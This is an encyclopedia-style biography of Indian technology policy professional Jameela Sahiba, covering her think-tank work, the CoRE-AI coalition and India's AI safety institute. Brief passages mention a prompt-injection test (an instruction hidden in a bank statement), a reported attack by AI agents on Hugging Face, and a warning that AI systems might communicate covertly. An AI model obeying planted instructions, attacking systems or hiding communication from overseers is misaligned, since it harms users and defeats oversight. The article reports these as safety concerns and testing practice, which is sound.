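# Jameela Sahiba: technology policy work at The Dialogue in New Delhi

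## Education, parliamentary work and post at The Dialogue

Jameela Sahiba is an Indian law graduate who works on artificial intelligence policy at The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank that studies technology, society and public policy. She was an associate director there in January 2026. Earlier, she was chief of staff to a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament. In September 2024 she spoke for the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), a group of companies, start-ups, universities and research bodies whose daily work The Dialogue runs. The next month she published an article on how India should design an AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI systems and studies their risks.

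The public record of her career is short, consisting mainly of two author biographies, the signed article, a quotation in a company's press release and an entry in a white paper's list of contributors. This is fairly normal for her line of work, because think tanks often publish under the organisation's name, their meetings with officials rarely leave public minutes, and politicians deliver words that their aides draft. The short record is therefore weak evidence of how much or how little she has done.

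### Law school and Amar Patnaik's office

The fullest account of her early career is *Jameela Sahiba*, a contributor biography on the Indian business news site TheCapTable. According to the biography, she earned her law degree at Symbiosis Law School, a private institution in Pune, western India, then served as chief of staff in Amar Patnaik's office before joining The Dialogue. The biography doesn't include years or the name of the degree. YourStory, another Indian business site, carries identical text, so the two count as one source.

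A second biography, Tech Policy Press' *Jameela Sahiba*, describes her as "a lawyer by training". Neither biography mentions court work, a law firm or enrolment with a state bar council, which law graduates in India need to become advocates.

Patnaik represented the eastern state of Odisha in the Rajya Sabha from 2019 to 2024. He had previously been an officer of the Indian Audit and Accounts Service, the corps that audits government spending, according to Oneindia's *Dr. Amar Patnaik*. EPIC India's *Dr. Amar Patnaik*, a profile from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute in India, adds a doctorate in institutional economics and a habit of writing on finance, technology and the environment. His party during those years was the Biju Janata Dal, which then governed Odisha, and he was general secretary of its parliamentary office in Delhi, as Bridge India's *Amar Patnaik* notes.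 (He moved to the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs India, in 2025. Sahiba was at The Dialogue by then.)

Indian MPs have small offices and choose their staff's job titles, so "chief of staff" may not mean what it does in the United States Congress. An MP gets a modest monthly allowance for secretarial help, far less than a congressional office's budget for policy staff. Members who want researchers pay for them some other way or host a fellow from an outside scheme.

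The work follows the parliamentary calendar. Aides draft the questions a member asks to get a ministry's figures or intentions on the record. Before a debate on a bill, they write the member's speech and notes on the bill. Sometimes they draft a private member's bill, which has almost no chance of becoming law but gets a proposal into print. If the member sits on a committee, they may summarise the written evidence and suggest lines of questioning. They also deal with think tanks and other outside groups that want the member's attention. Sahiba probably did much of this herself as well as supervising others, though no source describes her duties in the office.

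IPAC, an international alliance of legislators concerned with China, lists Patnaik in its profile *Amar Patnaik MP* as a member of the finance committee and of the joint committee on personal data protection. The joint committee drew members from both houses and spent two years on India's Personal Data Protection Bill before it reported in December 2021. The government withdrew the bill in 2022, and Parliament passed a different data protection law in 2023. No source shows that Sahiba, who served as Patnaik's chief of staff, worked on the bill, and it is unclear whether she was in his office while the committee was sitting. Indian parliamentary committees meet in private, so an aide's help with one would leave little public record.

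Her dates in Patnaik's office are uncertain, like most of her dates. She can't have started before Patnaik entered the Rajya Sabha in 2019, and she had left by October 2024. An undated biography on TheCapTable lists "over 4.5 years" of policy experience. It doesn't mention CoRE-AI, a coalition launched in July 2024, so it may have been written before then. If it was written shortly before the launch, her policy career began around 2019, which would fit an early move to Patnaik's office. This date is a guess, since it relies on the biography's omission of CoRE-AI.

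### The Dialogue

Kazim Rizvi founded The Dialogue in 2017. In an interview with Crayon Data, *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018), he credited the start to "a few frustrated Indians" who wanted policy debate in the country to rest on better research. The think tank initially covered strategic affairs, sustainability and development as well as technology. Rizvi had previously worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda, and then led communications on energy policy at the British High Commission in New Delhi. Sahiba, who joined The Dialogue later, also had experience of working in a politician's office.

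Rizvi still appears to lead The Dialogue. *Kazim Rizvi*, a speaker profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives his title as founding director and lists a September 2025 discussion on bringing developing countries into an American-led AI alliance.

An organisation like this tries to influence policy that it has no power to make. Usually, a ministry first publishes a draft bill or set of rules and invites comments, normally for some weeks. The think tank's researchers read the draft clause by clause, write a submission that proposes changes, and often commission a survey or a cost estimate to support it. They hold a roundtable where companies, academics and officials argue over the text, ask for meetings with the ministry, brief MPs who may speak on the bill, and place articles in the press. Rizvi described much the same method to Crayon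 Data, which was to write research in simple language and then work to get it to "the right people". He also wanted the public to read it.

In 2018 The Dialogue argued in a paper that AI development depends on letting data move across borders, and that developers should build privacy protections into AI systems from the start. Rizvi opposed data localisation, the requirement that companies store data about Indians on servers in India. He told Crayon Data that it could cost up to 1% of growth and that a study by The Dialogue found start-ups and small businesses would suffer most. He did not explain in the interview how the growth figure was calculated. In 2024 the organisation surveyed opinion on the draft Digital Competition Bill, which the government published that March to restrain anti-competitive conduct by large technology companies. Telecom Live's *Proposed Digital Competition Bill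 likely to hurt MSMEs and startups* reported the conclusion that limits on tailored advertising and bundled services could disrupt the small firms that rely on the big platforms.

Both arguments focus on small firms, but their conclusions also suit large technology companies, so it is reasonable to ask who funds The Dialogue. Rizvi named no funders to Crayon Data, and ITIF's profile of him lists none. The overlap in positions doesn't establish who the funders are. Many economists oppose localisation without being paid to, and small businesses that sell through a large platform have their own reasons to worry about new rules for it. But the available evidence doesn't show who paid for the survey on the competition bill, which readers would want to know when weighing its findings.

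### Her posts there, and how far the biographies can be trusted

Sahiba's title at The Dialogue has changed at least once. *India’s AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024), her proposal of 22 October 2024, lists her as senior programme manager for the artificial intelligence vertical (the organisation's word for a team with its own subject). TheCapTable lists the same rank but a broader job, in which she leads a vertical covering emerging technology as well as AI and also runs the think tank's outreach to Parliament and government. The two descriptions are compatible. They may date from different times, or she may have left the outreach out of her byline because it would not interest international readers.

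The most recent source, *India's AI Future* (Ramachandran, 2026), lists her as "Associate Director, The Dialogue". O.P. Jindal Global University published this white paper in January 2026. Both biographies still list her as senior programme manager, so they are probably out of date. She was most likely promoted in the fifteen months between the article and the white paper. Her start date at The Dialogue is unknown, as is whether she has changed positions since January 2026.

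Contributors usually write their own author biographies, and editors seldom check much beyond the name and employer. The biographies are still useful evidence of her education and employment, because people rarely invent a degree from a named law school or a job with a named MP, which former classmates and colleagues could easily contradict. They also indicate how she wanted readers to see her job, but they are weak evidence of what she achieved. TheCapTable's biography credits her with driving the "responsible and impactful integration" of AI but gives no details that would let a reader test the claim. It also mentions several opinion articles without giving their titles.

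Profiles of this kind can also be partly out of date, as Patnaik's is. After he changed parties, IPAC corrected the party name in *Amar Patnaik MP* but changed nothing else. The page still describes him as a sitting MP and a member of the data protection committee, which had finished its work more than three years before he switched. The correct party name is therefore no evidence that the rest of the page is current. Sahiba's biographies need the same caution, because "currently" in an undated paragraph means only that the statement was true when someone wrote it.

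### Policy areas

AI is the only field in which several independent sources document her work. One is the article under her own name. Another is a September 2024 press release in which SAS, an American analytics software company, quoted her as speaking for CoRE-AI's secretariat. The third is the Jindal white paper, for which she sat on a seven-member expert panel on AI governance and ethics with three academics from the university, a lawyer from the firm Anand & Anand, an analyst from the defence research institute MP-IDSA and the founder of a company called Ideafarms. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads on AI policy, also contributed to the paper.

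The white paper argues that India should follow a "third way" in AI governance, distinct from the American preference for light regulation and the Chinese preference for state control. Its proposals on ethics include audits of high-impact systems for harm linked to caste, gender, disability or language. It also calls for trials, in areas such as farming and health, in which communities own the data about them and share its benefits, and for governance councils that include affected groups alongside government and industry. Sahiba's place on the list shows that a university group regarded her as someone to consult on AI governance. However, Ramachandran presents the proposals as a synthesis of the panels' discussions and attributes none to individual members, so readers cannot tell which ideas Sahiba proposed, supported or opposed.

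The Dialogue has worked on data protection since at least 2018, when Rizvi was criticising the draft bill's exceptions to consent and questioning the independence of the planned regulator. Sahiba's colleague Kamesh Shekar, head of the privacy and data governance vertical, leads that work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Kamesh Shekar*. No report, article or consultation response connects Sahiba to it by name. Her time with Patnaik is the closest link, and it is only circumstantial.

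Much the same is true of platform regulation, the rules on what online companies owe their users and competitors. Telecom Live attributed the competition survey to The Dialogue as an organisation. Shekar's listed interests include platforms' liability for what their users post and the spread of misinformation on social media. He also lists AI governance, so Sahiba is not the only person at the think tank with an interest in the subject where her work is best documented. The Dialogue works in all three areas, but no source shows what part, if any, she has had in its work on platform liability or misinformation.

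TheCapTable's biography is the only source for her outreach to Parliament and government. In a think tank, this job usually means briefing MPs and their aides, arranging meetings between researchers and officials, and getting submissions to someone who will read them before the deadline. A former chief of staff is a natural choice for it, because she would have received such approaches herself and would know which ones an MP's office ignores. This is the part of her work that outsiders are least able to check, because no public document names an MP she briefed or a parliamentary question that came out of a meeting she arranged.

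## Work for the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI, and public appearances

The public record contains a little of Sahiba's work for CoRE-AI and almost nothing of her outreach to officials. In September 2024, when CoRE-AI was about eleven weeks old, she gave a four-sentence welcome to a new member on behalf of The Dialogue, the coalition's secretariat.

### Launch, members and aims

CoRE-AI launched in mid-July 2024 with more than 30 members. KNN India's *CoRE-AI Unites Google, Microsoft And AWS For Ethical AI Development in India* (2024) lists Google, Microsoft, AWS and the Indian IT services firm Infosys among them. It also names Ashoka University, the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore and two start-ups: CoRover.ai, which created BharatGPT, and Beatoven.ai, which works on AI music. By the end of September, the coalition had more than 35 members.

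Two members of the executive committee and Rizvi of The Dialogue spoke about the launch. According to Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, Suparna Singh, chief executive of Frammer AI, called for incentives for AI innovation in India. Sangeeta Gupta of NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade association, wanted conditions that would help organisations adopt AI. Rizvi stressed the need for diverse perspectives on how to govern AI.

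The companies had recent reason to want an organised channel to government. In March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get its explicit permission before deploying under-tested or unreliable AI models. After industry objected, the ministry replaced the order with one that required warning labels. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a joint report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a New Delhi digital rights group, describes the episode. No source connects it to CoRE-AI's founding four months later, but the coalition planned to lobby from the start. BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI* lists conveying the views of industry, academia and start-ups on AI regulation to the government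 as one of its purposes.

S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, sent a video message to the launch event. He said that the government welcomed contributions from a wide range of players and that he was confident the forum would help India lead on AI. He expected "a robust framework" to emerge from these contributions. In the passage Dixit quoted, he did not endorse voluntary guidelines or rule out legislation.

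The coalition set up four working groups. One would promote Indian AI innovation, another would develop AI governance frameworks, and a third, on "human-centred AI", would look after human well-being and social values. Press accounts differ on the fourth, "DPI and AI". Dixit says it covers data protection and privacy, while KNN India expands DPI as Digital Public Infrastructure and says the group covers AI in welfare delivery and digital inclusion. KNN India is probably right, because DPI in India usually means shared state-backed systems such as the Aadhaar identity number and the UPI payment network.

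CoRE-AI's announced members were start-ups, other companies, universities, research organisations and think tanks. This is a narrower group than is usual for a multistakeholder body, as CoRE-AI calls itself, since the term normally covers government, companies, researchers and civil society together. The government sent good wishes but does not appear as a member. Launch coverage named fewer than a third of the members, none of them a trade union or civil liberties group, though the rest may include some.

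### The secretariat, and what the coalition has produced

Members of a coalition like this have other jobs and meet occasionally, so between meetings the secretariat recruits members, proposes agendas, circulates papers, keeps in touch with the ministry and answers the press. It also usually writes the first draft of any joint document, which gives it most of its influence, since members tend to amend a draft rather than replace it. But it can't go far beyond what members will accept. A large company that dislikes a draft can ask for changes or leave, so joint positions are often cautious.

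As the secretariat, The Dialogue therefore had a good opportunity to shape what CoRE-AI said about regulation. It is unclear how much Sahiba contributed to this. Her biography on Tech Policy Press mentions that The Dialogue is the secretariat but does not list a post for her in it.

It is also unclear what CoRE-AI has produced. It set out to write voluntary guidelines and standards for industry, contribute to regulatory frameworks, encourage partnerships between companies and government, and publish resources and updates on its own website. No source up to 2026 documents a finished guideline, a method for assessing risk or a formal submission to a ministry under the coalition's name. This doesn't prove that the coalition was idle, since coalitions sometimes send comments to officials without publishing them, and a working group can meet for a year before it agrees on anything.

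### The SAS statement

The analytics company SAS announced on 30 September 2024 that it had joined the coalition and would use the working groups to develop models of AI governance. Its data ethics practice, set up in 2021, was to supply the expertise.

Sahiba appears in the release as "Secretariat, CoRE-AI". She said she was delighted to welcome the company and that its knowledge of AI governance and ethical frameworks would be "invaluable in shaping India's approach to responsible AI evolution". She expected its membership to help the coalition use AI to benefit society while reducing the risks.

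Sahiba's quotation in the release reveals very little about her views. A company that joins a coalition commonly asks the host for a friendly quotation, and its communications staff may suggest the wording. Her four sentences could apply to any other member with an interest in ethics if the name were changed. They don't address the questions that divide people in her field, such as whether companies should have to submit to outside audits or who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Her comments on benefits and risks restate the coalition's published mission. The release's main value for the historical record is as good evidence that she was authorised to speak for the secretariat on that date.

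### Voluntary guidelines and their critics

CoRE-AI bases its case for voluntary guidelines on the differences among AI systems. The coalition proposed a "principles-based approach", which generally means that a guideline specifies a result, such as fairness, and each company chooses how to achieve it. Risk assessments would determine how much care a system needs. A music generator would presumably need lighter checks than a model that screens loan applicants, and one detailed rule for both would probably be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. KNN India reported that the coalition hoped to shift attention from restricting AI to making ethics an integral part of its development. This would give the public more reason to trust AI, and BOOM describes public trust as the coalition's main goal.

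Supporters of voluntary codes usually add that these codes are quick to write and revise. The argument has some merit, since India spent years on its data protection law, and an AI law that took as long would regulate products that companies had replaced long before.

The coalition wanted to help develop regulation as well as offer guidelines, so it didn't present the guidelines as a complete substitute for law. In *NEW*, a short Substack post about the launch, nihalkrishan reported that the coalition planned to distinguish between regulating AI and regulating responsible AI practices. This could mean that the law should govern how companies build and use AI, but not the underlying technology. That would make some practices compulsory, and the launch coverage doesn't indicate which ones, if any, the coalition would accept as legal duties.

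In a February 2026 report, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation argue that voluntary commitments are too weak. They are criticizing the Indian government's policy, and the report's main text does not mention CoRE-AI or Sahiba, but the argument also applies to the coalition's approach.

They use hiring as an example. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects a woman because of her caste. Indian law already prohibits some discrimination of this kind, but she has to prove it, and the employer and the software company hold the evidence. Neither has a specific legal duty to disclose how the tool works, and she may never learn that software assessed her. If she reaches court, the employer can blame the developer for a biased model, and the developer can blame the employer for using it without proper supervision. The two groups want the law to require disclosure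 and set clear liability rules in advance, and they also want independent audits for high-risk uses.

This objection is serious because voluntary codes work best on companies already inclined to behave well. A company whose tool discriminates has more to lose from disclosure than a careful competitor does, and it can decline to sign.

A second gap concerns the state's own use of AI. The two groups describe a family database in the state of Haryana whose errors deprived people of their old-age and widows' pensions, in some cases because it had listed them as dead. An industry code might improve the software a company sells to a welfare department, but it wouldn't oblige the department to check the results or restore a pension. If CoRE-AI's fourth working group does deal with welfare delivery, its members face this problem directly.

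Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Infosys belong to CoRE-AI, which hopes to advise the government on regulation. They would probably have to comply with any binding AI law, so they have a reason to prefer guidelines that they write themselves. The coalition also includes people who know how the systems are built and where they fail, and officials need that knowledge. The members' interests aren't identical, since a large company can afford a compliance department and might tolerate rules that would put a start-up out of business. Still, a recommendation from CoRE-AI in favour of voluntary measures should carry less weight than the same recommendation from a body with nothing at stake.

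The coalition has no public response to these criticisms on record, but it could reply in several ways. The easiest reply is that its approach matches official policy. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) notes that the guidelines MeitY issued in November 2025 also rely partly on voluntary measures. This makes CoRE-AI's position mainstream in India but doesn't show that it is right, because the critics think the ministry has made the same mistake.

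A better reply is that binding rules can also do damage, and the coalition could cite its own critics to support this. In February 2026 the ministry issued compulsory rules on AI-generated images, audio and video, which require platforms to disable unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation warn that such a short deadline will push platforms to remove lawful speech as a precaution. They also doubt that some of the labelling requirements are technically feasible. However, they object only to badly designed obligations and still support obligations in general. The example is a stronger argument for careful drafting and consultation than for leaving the matter to companies.

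The coalition could also present a voluntary code as a trial run for legislation. Companies could, for example, try a test for bias and report what it cost and what it found, and Parliament could later make the useful parts compulsory. This would persuade people only if outsiders could see who had signed and whether they had kept their promises. Google, OpenAI and other companies set a precedent at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when they agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, in France, so anyone could check afterwards who had done so. The launch coverage of CoRE-AI includes no comparable deadline or promised document.

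### Collaborators and a summit panel

Few named people outside Patnaik's office and the Jindal white paper have a documented working connection with Sahiba. Rizvi, her colleague at The Dialogue, spoke publicly for the coalition at its launch. Sahiba also spoke for the coalition, and Singh and Gupta sat on its executive committee, so she may well have dealt with both, but no source describes joint work. The release that quoted her also carried SAS's statement from Reggie Townsend, the head of its data ethics practice, but this shows only that their organisations were working together.

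Sahiba has one public appearance on record, on the panel for "Policymakers' Dialogue on AI, Policy Evolution, and the Rule of Law" on 16 February 2026, the opening day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Khatter (2026) reported it in *THE TALK*, a daily bulletin from CUTS International, an Indian research and advocacy group. An organiser's programme or a recording would be firmer evidence, but the bulletin lists the whole panel and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

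Her fellow panelists included two Indian MPs, Sasmit Patra of the Rajya Sabha and Mathukumilli Sribharat of the Lok Sabha, and Mahaveer Singhvi, an additional secretary at the Ministry of External Affairs. The German panelists were Kristina Sinemus, from the digital ministry of the state of Hesse, and Markus Siewert, who runs a think tank at the Technical University of Munich. The other two were Ivana Bartoletti, head of privacy and AI governance at the IT company Wipro, and the lawyer Pravin Anand.

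According to Khatter's summary, the speakers emphasised India's preference for "soft-touch, guardrail-based regulation". They recommended consulting affected groups early, testing policies in pilots, and creating bodies to test AI systems and certify their quality. They also wanted more investment in Indian research and start-ups. Most of this is close to CoRE-AI's approach, but the bulletin does not attribute remarks to individual speakers, so it is unknown what Sahiba argued.

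The bulletin lists her as "Associate Director, AI and Public Affairs". This title is longer than the one in the Jindal white paper and suggests that she had kept her outreach work alongside her work on AI.

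## Her proposal for India's AI safety institute, and what India did

Sahiba set out her own views most fully in an article published on 22 October 2024 in Tech Policy Press, an American online publication. The article is under 1,000 words long and consists mostly of recommendations with brief reasons. The Indian government was already considering an AI safety institute, and Sahiba expected it to come under Safe and Trusted AI, part of the government's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, so she wrote about how to design it.

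### What she recommended

Sahiba began with the AI safety bodies of three other countries. Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute like a start-up inside government, with flexible staffing, and she concluded that a safety body needs to move quickly because AI changes quickly. The United States had placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had brought together more than 280 organisations to help write guidelines, and Sahiba admired the scientific basis of that work. Singapore had given the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre. She valued the centre's emphasis on making clear how AI-generated content is produced and spread.

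The British and American lessons are in tension, because a start-up can drop a failing project within a week, while a consortium of 280 organisations has to consult its members first. Sahiba wanted India's institute to be adaptable and to work through a multistakeholder network of universities, companies, start-ups and civil society. She didn't discuss the tension, but the hub-and-spoke model she recommended might ease it. A central hub would drive the agenda and coordinate the partner organisations, or spokes, which would do much of the work. A small hub can change its plans fairly easily while its partners keep their own staff and expertise.

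She wanted the institute to concentrate on application-level safety, meaning safety measures for a particular use of AI, and named healthcare, finance and logistics as sectors to cover. It would advise policymakers and companies as well as test systems and set standards. Her reason was that the harm from an AI system depends partly on the society where it is used. India has many languages and cultures, and an institute that relied only on technical tests would miss some of the harm.

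Abroad, she hoped the institute would promote safety measures suited to emerging economies and help connect rich and developing countries. She thought it could be the first in the Global South. That is debatable because Singapore, which already had one, belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations. But Singapore is a small, rich city-state, and its tests would be of little use for judging an AI system for Indian farmers.

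### Illustration: a lender's credit-scoring tool

Sahiba gave no worked example of application-level safety, so this one is invented. An Indian lender pays for access to a general-purpose language model and builds a tool on it. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their loan application and bank statements. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 60.

An application-level check would begin with the lender's decisions. Suppose 800 applicants in each of two districts would repay their loans. The tool approves 720 of them in the first district, where most applicants have salaries, but only 520 in the second, where most people farm. It turns away 10% of the good borrowers in the first district and 35% in the second. This might be because the lender's designers treated a regular monthly deposit as a sign of reliability, when farmers earn most of their money at harvest.

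The examiner would also ask whether the applicant's postal code stands in for caste, whether the tool misreads documents in Odia, and whether a rejected applicant gets a reason and a chance to appeal. A test of the underlying model would miss nearly all of this, because the lender chose the data, the cut-off score and the appeals process.

The check is difficult in practice because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of low scorers and accept the losses, or look for rejected applicants' repayment records with other lenders.

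A test of the model itself would look for different faults. Testers might hide an instruction in a bank statement telling the model to award a score of 95, and see whether it follows it. They would try to make the model reveal personal information from its training data. They would also check whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, which an examiner of lending decisions has no reason to try. Since a lender, an insurer and a hospital may all use the same model, one test could find a flaw that three application-level checks would each have to find separately.

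Application-level work is a sensible priority for a country whose companies mostly build on other people's models, but it misses some dangers, even in finance. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, describes two steps by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. On 24 June 2026 it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems that banks and other lenders buy from outside suppliers. Earlier that month it had told banks to assess the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI, the most capable models. A bank that uses no AI still faces those cyber risks because attackers can use AI against it, and examining a bank's credit tool would not reveal them.

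### What the article leaves out

Sahiba described what the institute should do but not how it could make anyone cooperate. She proposed no legal powers for it. She didn't say what would happen if the lender in the illustration refused to hand over its lending data, or what the institute could do about a tool it found unsafe. She wanted the institute to be "well-funded" but gave no figure or source of money.

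She also proposed no rule on access to models before release. In August 2024, the American institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before their public release. Sahiba discussed the American consortium but not these agreements, which were arguably the more important lesson for an institute that wanted to test models itself. An institute that checks applications needs early access less, since it can examine a tool already in use, but by then a faulty lending tool may have been turning away good borrowers for months.

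The hub-and-spoke proposal has no way to settle disputes among partners. Its spokes would include companies that sell AI systems and civil society groups that criticise them. If they disagreed about how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable, either the hub would decide, which would make the partners advisers, or everyone would have to agree, which would let a company block a standard its own product fails. Sahiba was well placed to see this problem because she had spoken three weeks earlier for CoRE-AI, whose members include Google and Microsoft.

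Finally, she said little about dangers from the most capable models. Under AI safety, she listed the ethical design of algorithms, privacy, security and bias. She asked for researchers who would track "emerging AI-related harms", which could include AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of human control, but she named neither. This was defensible in 2024, when no Indian company was close to building such models, but it is much harder to defend now. In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, called for regulation and guardrails. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

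The article is short, but it could have included a paragraph on the institute's powers. Readers would then know whether she wanted a regulator, a testing laboratory or a research network, which need very different staff and budgets.

### Chaudhuri's alternative

Five weeks before Sahiba's article, Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, a research centre in New Delhi, had come to a different conclusion about the same three foreign institutes. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) asked why India needed to follow any of them.

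He based what he called "loose thoughts" on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society, who were divided. Supporters believed an institute could supply testing skills that the government lacked and stop rich countries from writing the global norms alone. Sceptics expected another layer of bureaucracy in a field where many ministries were already involved, and some suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it.

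Chaudhuri proposed a centre that would leave domestic regulation to the ministries. It could be based at a leading technology university or a hub for social-impact projects, and it "does not even need to be called an institute". Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there with Germans and Americans on uses of AI in farming, water and health. The centre would offer cheap computing power and adapt open-source language models with data from India and similar countries.

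Chaudhuri and Sahiba both wanted the institute to have a network of partners, pay attention to Indian conditions and serve as a bridge to other developing countries. They disagreed mainly over how close it should be to rule-making. Sahiba wanted it to help write standards and advise policymakers, which would bring it close to regulation even without powers of its own.

Chaudhuri's design does more to reassure the sceptics, since a company will probably be more open about its product's faults with people who can't punish it. But his centre sounds more like a place for building AI applications than for finding their faults. Its staff might be reluctant to announce that a farming tool they had helped to develop was unsafe. Sahiba's proposal at least keeps testing among the institute's main jobs. Neither author proposed a budget or a way to get access to the leading companies' models.

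### The institute India announced

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a government event page. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published the next day, describes a hub-and-spoke model with universities, research bodies and private companies as partners. The institute would support research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity".

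The plan is close to what Sahiba had recommended three months earlier, but the similarity doesn't show that she influenced it. The government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024) on 20 December. No source names her among the participants. Others had been making similar proposals, including the supporters of an institute whom Chaudhuri described and an August essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which described India's part in that May's Seoul ministerial statement on AI as a sign of political appetite for a national institute. The hub-and-spoke model was also familiar, since India's public telemedicine service already used it.

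The government's version gave the hub more control than Sahiba's article implied. In its call for partners, IndiaAI said that each would set up a dedicated cell and that the institute would allocate the work among them. This arrangement doesn't establish whose view prevails when two partners disagree about a finding.

TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* reported that each cell needed a leader with more than ten years' AI experience and at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at the ministry in Delhi. Partners also had to pay at least half of a project's cost. A large university or company could manage that, but many of the start-ups and civil society groups that Sahiba wanted as spokes could not.

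IndiaAI's announcement also omitted civil society, naming only academia, start-ups, industry and government departments. But civil society did take part in practice. When the government chose five more projects under Safe and Trusted AI in October 2025, one went to Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, a social enterprise that produces data for AI. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that their project was on gender bias in AI for farming, which is application-level work of the kind Sahiba had in mind. The other projects were on detecting deepfakes and cloned voices and testing the security of generative AI.

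### Its place in the November 2025 guidelines

The ministry published its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras chaired the drafting committee. The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists the committee's members, who came from government, a law firm, Microsoft's Indian research laboratory and elsewhere. Sahiba was not on the committee.

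Under *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the institute would test AI systems, study emerging risks, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would also advise policymakers and industry, as Sahiba had wanted. The committee said the institute "can" operate on a hub-and-spoke model, with a secretariat to support it. Its recommendation of "adequate resources" was no more precise than Sahiba's call for a "well-funded" institute.

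Ravindran's committee preferred to regulate applications of AI and not the underlying technology, which fits Sahiba's emphasis on application-level safety. But Sahiba seems to have pictured the institute leading on safety across sectors, while the committee left enforcement to the existing regulators. The central bank would deal with the lender's credit tool, and the institute would supply expertise. The committee also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which made compulsory testing before release unlikely, at least at that stage.

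The guidelines go further than her article does in addressing the most capable models. The committee listed loss of control among the main risks and warned that AI systems might develop covert ways to communicate with each other. It recommended human review of critical decisions and suggested automatic circuit breakers where humans are too slow, as in high-speed trading. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents where companies could report failures without the threat of penalties.

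### Its work by late 2026

It is unclear whether the institute fully exists. In the November 2025 guidelines, Ravindran and colleagues called it "recently established". Three months later, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, listed it among new institutions that the guidelines recommended creating. On 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. Six days later Shrivastava said that the mission would add projects after the institute's "formal constitution", which suggests that its legal or administrative basis was still incomplete 20 months after the announcement.

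Projects had nevertheless started. Shrivastava told the India Mobile Congress that 13 were in place under Safe and Trusted AI, according to Business Standard. The government had already chosen eight in its first round and five in October 2025, so it had probably added none in the following year.

At the same event Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. Without Indian benchmarks, testers have no common way to measure, for example, whether a chatbot's medical advice is as safe in Tamil as in English. Sahiba's recommendation on language and culture appears in official plans and in some of the projects, but Indian researchers still lack the benchmarks they need to carry it out.

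Her hope that emerging economies would have a voice has fared better, at least in speeches. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) describes how ministers and experts at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 discussed ways for developing countries to shape safety standards together. In July a junior foreign minister told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that India wanted AI to be safe and inclusive, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). After the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety, Shrivastava objected to the two countries setting rules without India and others. Diplomats and officials did this work, and there is little sign yet that the institute is leading it.

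Two of Sahiba's three foreign models had changed in the meantime. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to crime and national security, leaving out bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It stayed in NIST, with instructions to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both bodies continued to test advanced models, so they may still be useful partners for India on frontier risks, but they have less to offer on the social harms Sahiba wanted India's institute to study.

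### The change on regulation

The November 2025 guidelines concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law at that stage. But in April 2026 a new inter-ministerial body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026).

The clearest signal came in June, when Vaishnaw said in an interview that India might need a new law because the existing one, the Information Technology Act of 2000, predates modern AI. The interview appeared in Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). Nadkarni thought it seemed to contradict the government's earlier position, but noted that ministers might just cover AI in a planned revision of the 2000 act. In July S. Krishnan of the ministry said the time had "probably" come to consider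 a separate law, as reported in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

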